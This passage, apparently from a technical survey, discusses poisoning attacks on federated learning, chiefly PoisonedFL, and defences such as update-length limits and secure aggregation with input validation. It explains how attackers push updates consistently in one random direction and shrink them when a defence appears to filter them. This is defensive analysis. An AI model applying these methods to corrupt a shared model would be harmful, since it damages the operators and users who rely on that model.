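*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) shows that attackers who want to ruin the whole model can also spread their attack over many rounds by pushing in the same direction each time. Many earlier attacks choose a new direction in each round, so their effects partly cancel out. In one of these attacks, over 40 percent of the entries in the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next late in training. If each entry independently had a 40 percent chance of changing sign each round,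 100 equal pushes would typically move it only as far as 12 pushes in a constant direction.

In the PoisonedFL attack, the attackers pick a random direction once and send all their updates in that direction. They watch the global model to see whether it is moving that way. If it is not, they assume a defence is filtering out their updates and make them smaller. They need no information about honest clients or the defence. PoisonedFL defeated eight defences, including a norm limit, and often reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

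This does not contradict the calculation of $2qC/n$, which allows steady movement. The proportion of attackers also matters. The test that motivated PoisonedFL had 20 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones. If the fake clients all push in one direction with length $C$, the honest updates must point back by an average of $0.2C$ to keep the model in place. With one fake client per 1,000 genuine ones, $0.001C$ is enough. Honest clients can easily provide such a small correction if the model has become worse on their data, but not if the change affects only inputs they never see.

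The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which attackers are realistic. Sun and colleagues describe mobile systems with ten million or more devices, of which 100 to 1,000 take part in a round. With 1,000 per round, a single compromised phone would take part in about one round in 10,000. To match the share of attackers in their experiment, one in 30, an attacker would have to compromise about 330,000 phones. Xie and colleagues answer that attackers need not compromise real phones, because they can simulate phones on a laptop. Whether a length limit is enough depends partly on how well the operator can keep fake devices out. The limit is a weaker defence for a group of 30 hospitals, where one compromised member can take part in every round.

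The limit must also suit the length of honest updates. *FTA* (2023) reports that clipping weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on FEMNIST, where the limit was looser because honest updates were about four times as long as on one of the other datasets. Honest updates also get shorter as training proceeds, so a fixed limit lets attackers send updates that are increasingly long by comparison. Lycklama and colleagues instead set the limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. The server could find this median by secure counting with little overhead, because each client reports only one length.

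### What operators say they use

There is little public evidence that deployed systems enforce such limits against malicious clients. Bell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, cite large-scale use of secure aggregation for predictive typing and text selection, but they present input validation as a new extension, not as part of those services. Differentially private training also clips updates, but a modified client can ignore the limit if clients do the clipping themselves before masking their updates.

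Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with industry, that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit as a partner. This favours designs such as RoFL and ACORN, which need only one server, but it does not show that any operator has adopted them.
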